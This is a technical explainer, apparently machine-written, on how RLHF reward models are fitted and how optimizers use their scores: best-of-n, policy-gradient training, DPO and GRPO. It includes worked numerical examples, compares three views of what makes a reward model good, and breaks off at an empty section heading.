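# What a reward signal must get right depends on the optimizer that uses it

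## Reward signals and the four ways of using them

A reward signal is a number that rates an output of an AI system. Developers of language models may train a model on these scores, or have it write several answers and use the scores to choose which one the user sees. Any procedure that uses scores to get better outputs is an optimizer. Much of the practice grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their judgments, and the first model trains on those predictions. Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* traces the method's origins to economics, philosophy and optimal control.

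A language model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt, so a user who asks twice may get two different replies. Researchers treat the model as a policy, written $\pi(y \mid x)$, which gives the probability of response $y$ given prompt $x$. An optimizer starts from a policy, usually a model already trained to follow instructions, and raises the probability of responses that score well.

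### Why a proxy stands in for the true reward

The true reward is the quality that developers want. For a summary of a contract, that might be how well it serves the person who has to sign. Nobody can write this down as a formula. According to Lambert, people's preferences about a model's outputs do not reduce to a clearly defined loss function (the quantity that training tries to lower), so developers use records of people's choices instead.

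Preference records also have faults. According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 8*, preferences drift during and after labeling and depend on how the question is framed. On complex matters they can be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. Each preference also combines many qualities, such as helpfulness and honesty, into one judgment.

The optimizer receives a proxy reward, a score that stands in for the true reward. The usual theory, which *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sets out cleanly, assumes that some unknown true reward lies behind the comparisons. A developer fits a proxy to the comparisons, or downloads one already fitted, and hopes that raising the proxy will also raise the true reward.

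Experimenters who want to check that hope face the same difficulty, since they cannot observe the true reward either and human labels are expensive. A common workaround comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which used a fixed "gold-standard" reward model in place of human labelers. The gold model labels the data used to train a proxy, then scores the policy as it is optimized against that proxy. In such experiments "true reward" means the gold model's score, so the results show how a proxy differs from another model, and it may differ from people in other ways.

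### Fitting a reward model to comparisons

A reward model is a trained model that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number. Developers usually build it from a language model by replacing the layer that predicts the next word with a small layer that turns the model's final internal state into that number. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives sizes from 350 million to 70 billion parameters.

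The training data consist of a prompt, two responses and a mark showing which one a judge preferred. To get from such marks to scores, developers use a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assumes that each response has a hidden strength and that the judge's choices reflect the strengths with some noise. With $r(x,y)$ for the score, the probability that the judge prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

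$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If the scores are 2 and 1, the gap is 1 and the formula gives the first response a 73% chance of winning. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

Training adjusts the reward model so that the choices people really made come out as probable as possible. For each pair the loss is

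$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big),$$

where $y_w$ is the response the judge preferred and $y_l$ the other one. In the case with scores 2 and 1, the loss is 0.31 if the judge did choose the first response and 1.31 if the judge chose the second. So a pair in the wrong order pulls hard on the model, while a pair already in the right order, with a wide gap, hardly pulls at all.

The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so scores of 12 and 11 give the same 73% prediction as scores of 2 and 1. More generally, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) state in *Direct Preference Optimization* that adding an amount that depends only on the prompt to every score leaves the predicted preferences unchanged. Comparisons between answers to the same prompt therefore cannot establish whether a 3 on one prompt is as good as a 3 on another. A reward model is calibrated if its scores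 have a fixed meaning across responses and prompts, and the Bradley-Terry fit does not guarantee this.

Judges often rate responses on a scale, say from 1 to 5, but Lambert describes the most common practice as keeping only which response won, so the size of the difference is lost before training starts. A 5 against a 2 then counts the same as a 5 against a 4. For its Llama 2 language models, Meta used this information by requiring a wider gap in reward scores when the ratings were further apart. It dropped this requirement for Llama 3 because the benefit had shrunk.

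### Verifiers

For some tasks a developer can do without learned preferences. A verifier, in the narrow sense of the word, is a checker that accepts or rejects a response: a program that compares the final number in a mathematics answer with the known solution, or a set of unit tests that runs a piece of code. Its output is usually a 1 or a 0. (Usage varies. Venktesh, Rathee and Anand (2025), in *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling*, count trained reward models as verifiers too.)

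Unlike a Bradley-Terry score, a verifier's 1 means the same thing on every prompt. But a verifier gives every accepted response the same score, elegant or clumsy, and it exists only where someone can write the check. It is also still a proxy, since unit tests can miss a bug and a text-matching rule can reject a correct answer in an unexpected form. Venktesh and colleagues give the example of "2 hours" and "120 minutes", which mean the same thing but which a simple matcher treats as different.

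The outcome reward model falls between the two. It is trained to estimate the probability that an answer is correct. Each answer in its training data is labeled right or wrong without being compared to another answer to the same prompt, so its scores are at least meant to estimate a quantity with a fixed meaning. This difference comes from the training loss more than the subject matter. Lambert notes that if a developer pairs correct solutions with incorrect ones and trains on the pairs with the loss above, the result is still a Bradley-Terry model.

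### What happens to the scores

The same reward model can be used in several ways. *REWARDBENCH 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for reward models, lists reinforcement learning, labeling pairs for direct preference methods, filtering data, and selecting answers at inference time. To see how these differ, suppose a policy has given four responses to a prompt, with proxy scores of 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2.

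**Best-of-n and fine-tuning on selected samples.** In best-of-n, the system draws $n$ responses from the policy, scores them all and returns the one with the highest score. Here $n$ is 4. The user gets the response that scored 0.7, and the other three scores have no further effect. Lambert stresses that the model does not change. The next prompt requires another four draws.

A developer can make the gain permanent by fine-tuning the model on the selected responses, just as they would on human-written examples. This method is called rejection sampling. Developers usually select either the highest-scoring response to each prompt or the highest-scoring responses across all prompts. The two rules can choose quite differently. In an example of Lambert's with five prompts and four responses to each, the top five scores include two responses to one prompt and none to another. The second rule compares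 scores across prompts, which a Bradley-Terry fit alone does not justify.

**Policy-gradient training** is the reinforcement learning in RLHF. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and each update raises the probability of responses that scored above average and lowers the probability of the rest. The updated policy then generates new responses, and the loop repeats, often over thousands of batches.

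For each response, the update multiplies the direction of parameter change that makes the response more likely by the advantage, which is how much better the response scored than expected. In RLOO (REINFORCE Leave-One-Out), the expected score for each response is the average score of the others, so the update depends on all four scores and the distances between them. For the response with 0.7, the other three average 0.33, so its advantage is +0.37. The remaining advantages are −0.17 for the response with 0.3, +0.10 for the one with 0.5 and −0.30 for the one with 0.2.

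Two other versions are common in the literature. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) subtracts the whole group's average from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation, so multiplying every score by ten does not change the result. PPO (proximal policy optimization), the older standard, trains an additional model to predict the expected reward. It also limits how much a single batch can change the probability of any response, and GRPO uses the same limit.

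Left to itself, such training would move the policy wherever the scores led. The usual objective therefore subtracts a penalty for distance from the starting policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big),$$

averaged over the training prompts. The first term is the expected proxy reward. The second contains the KL divergence, which measures how far the new policy has moved from the old one:

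$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

The divergence is zero when the two policies agree and grows as the new policy gives more probability to responses that the old one rarely gave. If a policy moves from an even split between two answers to 90% and 10%, the divergence is about 0.37. $\beta$ sets the penalty per unit of divergence.

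According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer. Lambert reports that many developers now turn the penalty off when they use verifiers instead of learned reward models.

**Direct preference methods** train a model on pairs of better and worse responses, without a separate loop that maximizes a reward. The best known is direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. New variants still start from its loss. For example, *TLRS-DPO* (2026) adds risk scores for individual tokens, the word-pieces that a model reads and writes.

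DPO starts from the objective just given, which has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The best policy is the starting policy with each response reweighted by its reward, and $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities add up to one. With $\beta = 0.5$, a response whose reward is 0.5 higher than another's gains on it by a factor of about 2.7. Computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible response, which is far too expensive. But the equation can also be solved for the reward:

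$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The Bradley-Terry formula needs only the gap between two rewards on the same prompt, and in the gap $Z(x)$ cancels. Write $\rho(y)$ for the ratio of a response's new probability to its old one, $\pi(y \mid x) / \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$. What remains is a loss that contains the policy and no reward model:

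$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho(y_w) - \beta \log \rho(y_l)\big).$$

Lowering the loss makes the preferred response more likely relative to the other one. Here $\beta \log \rho(y)$ serves as the score, so the policy is also its own reward model.

The pairs may come from human judges, as in the original method, or from a reward model that ranks sampled responses. With a reward model, a developer might pair a response that scored 0.7 with one that scored 0.2. The loss uses only the order of the two responses, so it would be the same if the scores had been 0.21 and 0.20. At the start of training, every pair has equal weight because the new policy and the old one are identical. Later, pairs that the policy still ranks in the wrong order get more weight.

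**Search over partial answers.** A search procedure scores an answer while the model is still writing it, whereas the three families above score finished responses. In beam search, a common form, the model proposes several possible next steps, a scorer rates each unfinished answer, and the model extends the best few. These steps repeat until some answers are complete, and a last round of scoring picks among them. Venktesh and colleagues also list tree-shaped variants, which explore several lines of reasoning and develop the promising ones further. Like best-of-n, search uses computation when the model is run and leaves the model unchanged.

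The scorer in such a procedure is often a process reward model, which rates a chain of reasoning step by step. In the classic version, people mark each step as correct, neutral or incorrect, and the model learns to predict their marks. Lambert cautions that a correct step need not lead toward the solution. Since marking steps by hand is slow, many developers generate the labels by having a language model continue from a given step a fixed number of times. They count the step as correct if at least one continuation reaches the right answer. This label indicates whether the unfinished answer can still lead to the right one, and it depends on which model writes the continuations.

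### Ranking accuracy and overoptimization

Most evaluations of reward models measure ranking accuracy: the share of comparisons in which the proxy puts the truly better response first. With $r$ for the proxy and $r^*$ for the true reward, Razin and colleagues define it for a prompt $x$ as

$$\mathrm{acc} = \Pr_{\{y,\,y'\}}\Big[\operatorname{sign}\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big) = \operatorname{sign}\big(r^*(x,y) - r^*(x,y')\big)\Big],$$

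and average over prompts. Four responses make six pairs, so a proxy that swaps two neighbors in the true order and gets everything else right has an accuracy of five in six, or 83%. Random guessing gives 50%. Some benchmarks use a stricter format. That of Malik and colleagues mostly asks the reward model to pick the one correct response out of four, which brings guessing down to 25%.

The definition doesn't specify where the pairs come from, and their source can change the measured accuracy. A benchmark supplies a fixed set of responses, many of them from other models. During policy-gradient training, the reward model scores only the current policy's responses to the training prompts, and in best-of-n it scores responses to whatever users ask. In practice, a human label, another model's verdict or an answer key again determines which response counts as truly better, which is part of why Lambert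 calls reward-model accuracy "a proxy for a proxy".

A second term, overoptimization, describes the stage at which a policy's proxy reward still rises while the true reward falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton identify this as a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Lambert explains that overoptimization differs from overfitting because the policy does get better at earning the proxy reward, on new prompts as well as old ones, but the proxy itself is flawed.

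A reward model's accuracy doesn't reflect how an optimizer will use its ranking, or whether the optimizer depends on the size of the scores. Best-of-$n$ keeps the highest-scoring of $n$ responses, policy-gradient training weights every response by how far its score is from the average, DPO uses only the order within each pair, and search acts on scores for unfinished answers. What makes a reward model good may therefore differ among these four procedures.

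## Three views of what makes a reward model good

Researchers disagree about what makes a reward model good. Some want it to rank responses correctly across many subjects. Others want a limit on how much true reward can be lost by optimizing the reward model instead. A third group doubts that a reward model can be judged apart from the policy it trains and the training algorithm. Few researchers hold any of these views strictly, and most accept much of what the others argue.

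To see how the views differ, suppose a prompt has only three possible responses: a good one with a true reward of 1, a mediocre one with 0.5 and a bad one with 0. A proxy scores them 1, 0.9 and 0, so it ranks them correctly but overrates the mediocre one.

### Accuracy across many domains

On the accuracy view, a reward model that ranks responses correctly across many subjects is better for every use, and the proxy in the example is faultless. The case for this view starts from cost. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) grant in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* that the "ultimate test" of a reward model is whether it leads to a good language model. But that test requires training and evaluating a new language model for every candidate, which is far too slow and expensive for someone improving a reward model step by step. A cheap test that predicts the outcome would be worth having even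 if it sometimes erred. Malik and colleagues built their benchmark with the same aim.

Accuracy is a natural choice for such a test. It requires labels that show which response is better, but not a numerical value for the true reward. Developers also hope that raising the proxy will raise the true reward, which is more likely when the proxy orders responses correctly. Razin and colleagues criticize the reliance on accuracy, but they prove that no reward model can beat a perfectly accurate one for best-of-n. Frick and colleagues compared several measures of reward models with users' votes on the language models trained on them, and accuracy on human preferences predicted the votes best. They attribute this to accuracy checking every pair separately. A coarser measure, such as whether the reward model puts 20 language models in the same order as people do, averages over the individual judgments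 and loses that detail.

In the same experiment, a reward model's scores in its weakest categories were more informative than its average score. Frick and colleagues suggest that a language model in training can exploit a weakness in any domain, which is a reason to test many of them. Malik and colleagues test six domains: factuality, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several right answers. About 70% of their prompts are previously unreleased questions from real users. If they had reused prompts from the tests that developers run on finished language models, a high correlation with those tests might have come from the shared prompts.

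The Ties domain, where questions have several right answers, tests more than ranking. For example, "Name a color of the rainbow" has seven correct answers. To do well, a reward model must score all of them above every wrong answer, and the gap between right and wrong must be larger than the gaps among the right ones. So even this accuracy benchmark depends somewhat on the sizes of scores.

They also claim less for accuracy than the bare view does. Malik and colleagues say high accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for good RLHF training. They think a developer can use the benchmark to choose a finished reward model for best-of-n. For policy-gradient training, they advise using a high-scoring reward model's recipe to train a new one from the developer's own language model, because reward models built from a different model family often did little to improve the policy. Frick and colleagues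 tested only nine reward models and trained only with DPO, and they warn that PPO may have different requirements.

### Bounded error

On the bounded-error view, a proxy reward is good if optimizing it cannot produce a policy with high regret, meaning one whose true reward is far below the best achievable. The important quantity is the size of the proxy's errors on the behavior that optimization leads to.

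Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) argue for this approach in *STARC* by pointing out problems with the alternatives. A test set measures a reward's accuracy only on the kind of data it contains, and optimization moves the policy away from that data. Training a policy on the reward and inspecting the result takes a lot of computation, and if the result is bad, it is hard to tell whether the reward or the optimizer was at fault. Adding up the squared differences between the proxy and true rewards is also misleading. Multiplying every score by 100 makes the total enormous without changing how the reward ranks policies, while a reward with tiny scores is very close to its opposite, which ranks policies in reverse.

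Their solution is to standardize the two rewards before comparing them. They first remove every difference that cannot affect which of two policies earns more, then divide each reward by its overall size, and only then measure the distance $d$. Write $J^*(\pi)$ for the average true reward of a policy $\pi$. If the proxy rates $\pi_2$ at least as high as $\pi_1$, then

$$J^*(\pi_1) - J^*(\pi_2) \;\le\; U \cdot \big(\max_\pi J^*(\pi) - \min_\pi J^*(\pi)\big) \cdot d(r, r^*),$$

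where $U$ is a constant that is the same for all pairs of rewards. The left side is the true reward lost by following the proxy from $\pi_1$ to $\pi_2$. Skalse and colleagues prove a matching lower bound too, so a small distance is necessary for low regret as well as sufficient.

This standard is stricter than ranking accuracy because it concerns the order of policies, which are mixtures of responses. Under the proxy that scores the three responses 1, 0.9 and 0, a policy that gives the good response 90% of the time and the bad one 10% of the time has a true reward and a proxy reward of 0.9. A policy that always gives the mediocre response also has a proxy reward of 0.9, but its true reward is 0.5. An optimizer could move from the first policy to the second and lose 0.4 of true reward without changing the proxy reward. For a single prompt, the distance is zero only when the proxy equals the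 true reward up to a shift and a positive change of scale.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, apply similar reasoning to language models. They measure a reward model's quality on a prompt by its average squared error over responses from the starting policy:

$$\varepsilon^2(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)}\Big[\big(r(x,y) - r^*(x,y)\big)^2\Big].$$

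The average error can be small even when the error on a rare response is large. Suppose the starting policy gives a bad response once in 10,000 draws, and the proxy overrates it by one point. That response adds only 0.0001 to the average error. But best-of-n with 10,000 draws has a 63% chance of drawing it, and will return it if nothing else scores higher. Huang and colleagues therefore use both the average error and coverage to bound what any method of choosing a response can guarantee.

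The strength of this view is that its guarantees hold even in the worst case, though that can make them pessimistic. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that squared error may not be the tightest measure and that their bounds may be conservative. The distances are also still some way from practical use with language models. Skalse and colleagues tested theirs on small random environments with 32 states and four actions, where it tracked regret better than earlier distances did, and on a simulated arm that reaches for a target. In the arm test, estimation noise gave a distance of about 0.9 between two rewards whose true distance is zero, although the rewards were still in the expected order. Computing either the squared error or the distance exactly also requires the true reward.

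### Fit between reward, policy and algorithm

On the fit view, a reward model is good or bad only in combination with a particular learning algorithm and starting policy. Razin and colleagues object that benchmarks give everyone the same ranking of reward models. A reward model may give clearly different scores to the responses that one policy tends to produce, but nearly equal scores to those that another tends to produce. The second policy then has little to learn from, even if its responses are ranked correctly. When they trained several small language models with the same four public reward models, the best reward model depended on the language model being trained.

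*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument to individual errors, which it classifies as harmful, benign or beneficial according to their effect on policy-gradient training. The proxy with scores of 1, 0.9 and 0 shows why an error's category depends on the policy. If the policy often writes the mediocre response and hardly ever the good one, training may settle on the mediocre response for a long time, and the 0.9 score strengthens that tendency. A proxy that scored the mediocre response 0 would be less accurate, yet this policy might learn faster from it. A policy that already writes the good response often is much less likely to get stuck. In best-of-n, overrating the mediocre response does no harm, since the good response is chosen whenever it is among the samples.

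Shang and colleagues criticize both of the other views. Ranking accuracy treats all misrankings as equally bad. Distances between reward functions don't account for how training proceeds. A proxy can preserve the order of all policies and still make training slow, or it can change the order without doing any damage.

Supporters of the fit view still value accuracy. Razin and colleagues call it desirable because an accurate reward model is usually harder for a policy to exploit, and they present their result as a reason not to use accuracy alone. The fit view is hard to apply because each new policy calls for a new evaluation, so a developer can't choose from a standing list of good reward models. Shang and colleagues tried to build a usable measure on their theory. It ignores a misranking if every worse response still scores below the policy's average. Checking this requires samples from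 the policy but takes little computation compared with training. The measure usually predicted results better than plain accuracy did, though still weakly. So far, the fit view has been more useful for explaining why a general score can fail than for replacing it.

### Where the views part

To test whether correct ranking is enough, an experimenter can change the spacing between a reward model's scores while keeping their order, then train policies on both versions. If the resulting policies were equally good, that would favor the accuracy view. If the policies got worse as the distortion grew, whatever the starting policy, that would support the bounded-error view. If the same distortion ruined training for one starting policy but not for another, that would support the fit view.

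This test can separate the views only for optimizers that use the spacing. Accuracy can mislead even with DPO, where it should be safest because DPO ignores the spacing. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, had language models judge pairs of stories and used the verdicts for DPO, with fresh pairs from the policy as it changed. The judges that were more accurate on a fixed set of human-written stories often trained worse policies. Spacing cannot explain this, because the training used only verdicts. Perhaps the judges erred on different pairs once the policy was writing the stories. The experiment compared two kinds of judge that differed in both training and format, so it does not isolate a cause.

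**Whether every error does harm.** An accuracy score falls with each misranked pair, and the squared error grows with each wrong score. The bounded-error view doesn't require every error to hurt, since a bound describes the worst case. Shang and colleagues go further and claim that some errors help. An experimenter can test this by adding one error to an otherwise true reward, then training with and without the error. If training with the error never gave better results, treating all errors as harmful would be overcautious at worst.

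If it did better, that would support the fit view, but much would depend on how long the advantage lasted. Razin and colleagues found that, during the first couple of passes through the training prompts, training on a proxy could raise the true reward more than training on the true reward did. With longer training on a proxy, the true reward leveled off sooner and sometimes fell. A developer who stops early could still use the early advantage, though it offers little reassurance about the end result of optimization.

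Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, found that selection lost a much larger share of its possible gain than GRPO training did when both used the same faulty verifier. Unequal losses do not by themselves refute the accuracy view, since the more accurate of two verifiers could still be better in both uses. Stronger evidence against that view would be finding that one reward model works better for best-of-n and another works better for policy-gradient training from the same starting policy. Holders of the bounded-error view would also expect unequal losses, and would attribute them to how far each optimizer moves from the starting policy. Their explanation would gain support if the difference disappeared when experimenters compared the two uses at the same KL divergence.

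The main worry behind the bounded-error view is that a proxy's errors far from the data dominate. Researchers can test this by tracking the proxy's errors on the policy's own responses during training. The view gains support if those errors grow as the policy moves away from the data and account for the loss of true reward. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) describes a case where the errors did not grow. A judge model's scores stayed slightly below the true accuracy of a 1.7-billion-parameter policy throughout 100 training steps, although the policy's answers kept changing. The run was short and used questions with an answer key, so it shows that a reward can remain reliable under optimization, but not how often learned rewards do.

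The answer may also differ by optimizer. Shang and colleagues argue that, for a limited time, wrong scores on very improbable responses hardly affect policy-gradient training, whereas best-of-n will find those responses if it draws enough samples. If both results hold in practice, the danger from these errors is real but depends on the method. That would favor the fit view over a single bound for all methods.

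**Whether benchmark scores predict results** matters most to the accuracy view. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models respect individual users' preferences, validates its scores against results from best-of-n and PPO. But according to *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a higher score on the original RewardBench did not necessarily mean a better language model after RLHF. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained the same policy with two judges that had nearly equal benchmark scores, and the policy kept improving with one judge but collapsed with the other.

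Lai and colleagues still see a use for benchmarks. They found that the judge behind the collapse more often reached the right verdict for a wrong reason, and they propose scoring the reasons as well as the verdicts. If such a measure predicted results across many policies and optimizers, that would support an amended form of the accuracy view. If the ranking of reward models still changed with the policy under this measure, that would support the fit view. If errors on optimized responses predicted results better than any fixed test did, that would support the bounded-error view.

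Much of this evidence, including the experiments by Razin, Shang, Raychev and their colleagues, uses a learned model as the true reward. The model that Raychev and colleagues trained agreed with readers' votes on 79% of held-out pairs of human-written stories, but they caution that this does not show it is reliable on stories written by the trained policies. Frick and colleagues avoided this problem by collecting human votes on the finished language models. Answer keys also avoid it for questions that have them.

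## What each optimizer takes from the scores

Changing the gaps between a reward model's scores while keeping their order can ruin one optimizer's result and leave another's unchanged, because optimizers calculate different things from the scores. An optimizer is invariant to a change in the scores if the change never alters its result.

Take a prompt with only four possible responses, where the best response is also the rarest. Three proxies score them as follows.

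| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Response 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| True reward | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Proxy A | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Proxy B | 0 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 3 |
| Proxy C | 0 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

The starting policy earns an average true reward of 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.00. All three proxies have a ranking accuracy of 100%. A equals the true reward, and C is A divided by 100. B scores the best response far above the other three but gives those three nearly equal scores.

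### Best-of-n uses only the order

Best-of-4 returns response 1 only if all four draws are response 1, which has a probability of 0.4⁴ = 0.026. It returns response 2 if every draw is response 1 or 2 and at least one is response 2, which has a probability of 0.7⁴ − 0.4⁴ = 0.214. In the same way, response 3 has a probability of 0.9⁴ − 0.7⁴ = 0.416 and response 4 has 1 − 0.9⁴ = 0.344. The expected true reward is therefore

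$$0.214 \times 1 + 0.416 \times 2 + 0.344 \times 3 \approx 2.08.$$

The proxy scores appear nowhere in this calculation, so the answer is the same for A, B and C. Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, derive the general formula. If no two responses tie, it can be written as

$$\pi_n(y) = \big(F(y) + \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big)^n - F(y)^n,$$

where $F(y)$ is the probability that one draw from the starting policy scores lower than $y$. Any change that preserves the order leaves $F$ as it was. The change can even differ between prompts, for example cubing the scores on one prompt and halving them on another.

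Training can have this property too. Amini and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model to imitate best-of-n's output, so that users would get a similar result from a single draw. The training objective contains the reward only through $F$, and it closely resembles KL-penalized training with $\log F(y)$ in place of the reward. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains that KL-penalized training weights each response by an exponential of its reward, while best-of-n weights it by a power of its reward quantile, which is its rank among likely responses.

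### KL-penalized training uses the gaps

The optimum $\pi^*$ of KL-penalized training, from which DPO is derived, gives each response a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$. To see why, write $Z(x)$ for the sum of these weights, as before, and rearrange the training objective:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

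The first term on the right does not depend on $\pi$. The second is never positive and is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy.

Training therefore multiplies the odds of one response over another by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$, where $\Delta$ is the gap between their scores. Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding a constant to every score on a prompt leaves the optimal policy unchanged, even if the constant differs between prompts. If $\beta$ is fixed and the starting policy gives every response some probability, no other change to the scores leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

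With $\beta = 1$, each response in the example gets a weight equal to its starting probability times $e$ to the power of its score. Dividing each weight by the sum of the weights gives the response's new probability.

| | Weight under A | Weight under B | Weight under C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response 1 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| Response 2 | 0.815 | 0.303 | 0.303 |
| Response 3 | 1.478 | 0.204 | 0.204 |
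| Response 4 | 2.009 | 2.009 | 0.103 |
| Sum | 4.702 | 2.916 | 1.010 |
| Expected true reward | 2.08 | 2.31 | 1.01 |

Under A, for example, the expected true reward is (0.815 × 1 + 1.478 × 2 + 2.009 × 3) / 4.702 = 2.08, which matches best-of-4 to two decimals only by coincidence. Training on C achieves almost nothing because a gap of 0.03 hardly outweighs the penalty for leaving the starting policy.

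The policy trained on B earns more than the one trained on A, the true reward, but it also moves further from the start, to a KL divergence of about 1.00 compared with 0.54. If the developer lowers $\beta$ to 0.67 for A, that policy also moves by about 1.00 and earns 2.46, which is more than the policy trained on B earns.

### What rescaling can repair

C is a good reward in the wrong units. The optimum depends only on $r/\beta$, so training on C with $\beta = 0.01$ gives exactly the same policy as training on A with $\beta = 1$. Developers often correct for differences in scale by subtracting the mean of the scores and dividing by their standard deviation. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) proves that this makes two reward functions identical if they differ only by a constant and a positive change of scale. Razin and colleagues normalized the rewards in their experiments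 because multiplying every score by $c$ multiplies the reward variance by $c^2$ without separating the responses any better.

If the developer standardizes the scores over the starting policy's responses, both A and C become (−1, 0, 1, 2). B becomes (−0.34, −0.33, −0.32, 3.00), which has the same fault as before, because B's original gaps are 0.01, 0.01 and 2.98 and no single multiplier makes them equal. With the original scores, setting $\beta = 0.01$ would give the first two gaps their proper effect, but it would also multiply the odds of response 4 over response 3 by $e^{298}$, and the policy would give response 4 every time. That does no harm here because response 4 really is the best, but if it weren't, the KL penalty would no longer restrain the policy.

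Even the simple repair of C can fail when there are many prompts. Suppose the scores are spaced as in A on one prompt and as in C on another. With $\beta = 1$, the policy hardly changes on the second prompt, and with $\beta = 0.01$, the penalty hardly constrains it on the first. Standardizing all the scores together doesn't help, because it divides the scores on both prompts by the same number.

The reward's units matter because of the KL penalty. Hou points out that Adam, a common rule for turning gradients into parameter changes, cancels a rescaling of the whole gradient. Without the penalty, dividing every reward by 100 would therefore make little difference to training with Adam.

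### GRPO rescales each prompt separately

GRPO standardizes the scores within each group. Since a group contains responses to a single prompt, this cancels any constant added to that prompt's scores and any positive factor multiplying them, even if the constant and factor differ between prompts. It therefore corrects C even when other prompts have larger gaps.

If a group contains each of the four responses once, the advantages under both A and C are −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34. Under B they are −0.59, −0.58, −0.57 and +1.73. Training on A raises the probability of response 3, the second best, while training on B pushes it down almost as strongly as it does the worst response. GRPO therefore still depends on the relative sizes of the gaps between scores.

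A group of two is an exception. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) shows that the better response then always gets an advantage of +1 and the other −1. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the only gap in the group, so A, B and C all give the same updates.

For large groups, Vojnovic and Yun find that dividing by the standard deviation $\sigma$ acts like changing the penalty weight from $\beta$ to $\beta\sigma$. The penalty is weaker where scores are close together. They also find that GRPO's usual penalty leads to a different optimum from the exponential formula above. With two possible answers, large groups and a starting policy that sometimes gives the better one, training ends with a probability of at least

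$$\frac{1}{1+\beta^2}$$

on the better answer. At $\beta = 0.04$, the default in one widely used software library, that is 99.8%, however small the gap between the rewards. Training with the exponential optimum, the same $\beta$ and a gap of 0.01 would move an even split only to about 56%. The analysis leaves out GRPO's limit on the size of updates and describes where training settles, not how quickly it gets there. Still, it suggests a risk: GRPO can rescue a real difference that a reward model expresses in small units, but it can also turn a meaningless difference of the same size into a near-certain choice.

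The division also changes how much each prompt counts. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that subtracting the group mean gives the RLOO advantage multiplied by $(G-1)/G$, where $G$ is the group size. That factor is the same for every prompt, so of GRPO's two steps only the division changes the objective. Suppose the rewards are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let $p$ be the policy's chance of answering correctly. With large groups, GRPO then raises $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ where RLOO raises $p$ itself. A small improvement in $p$ counts

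$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

times as much as it otherwise would. This factor is 2 for a problem that the policy solves half the time and 4.6 for one that it solves 5% or 95% of the time.

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) calls this a difficulty bias. The paper's variant, Dr. GRPO, drops the division, which also makes the result depend on the scale of the rewards again. Bay and Yearick calculated that, across 215,608 mathematics problems with known success rates, the division raises the share of the objective's gradient that falls on very easy and very hard problems from 13.9% to 24.7%. In practice the effect may be small, at least in short runs. When Hou trained a 1-billion-parameter model with several variants of GRPO, Dr. GRPO beat the standard version by 0.3 and 1.8 percentage points in two runs, about as much as repeated runs of a single variant differed.

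### Pairs with a winner and a loser

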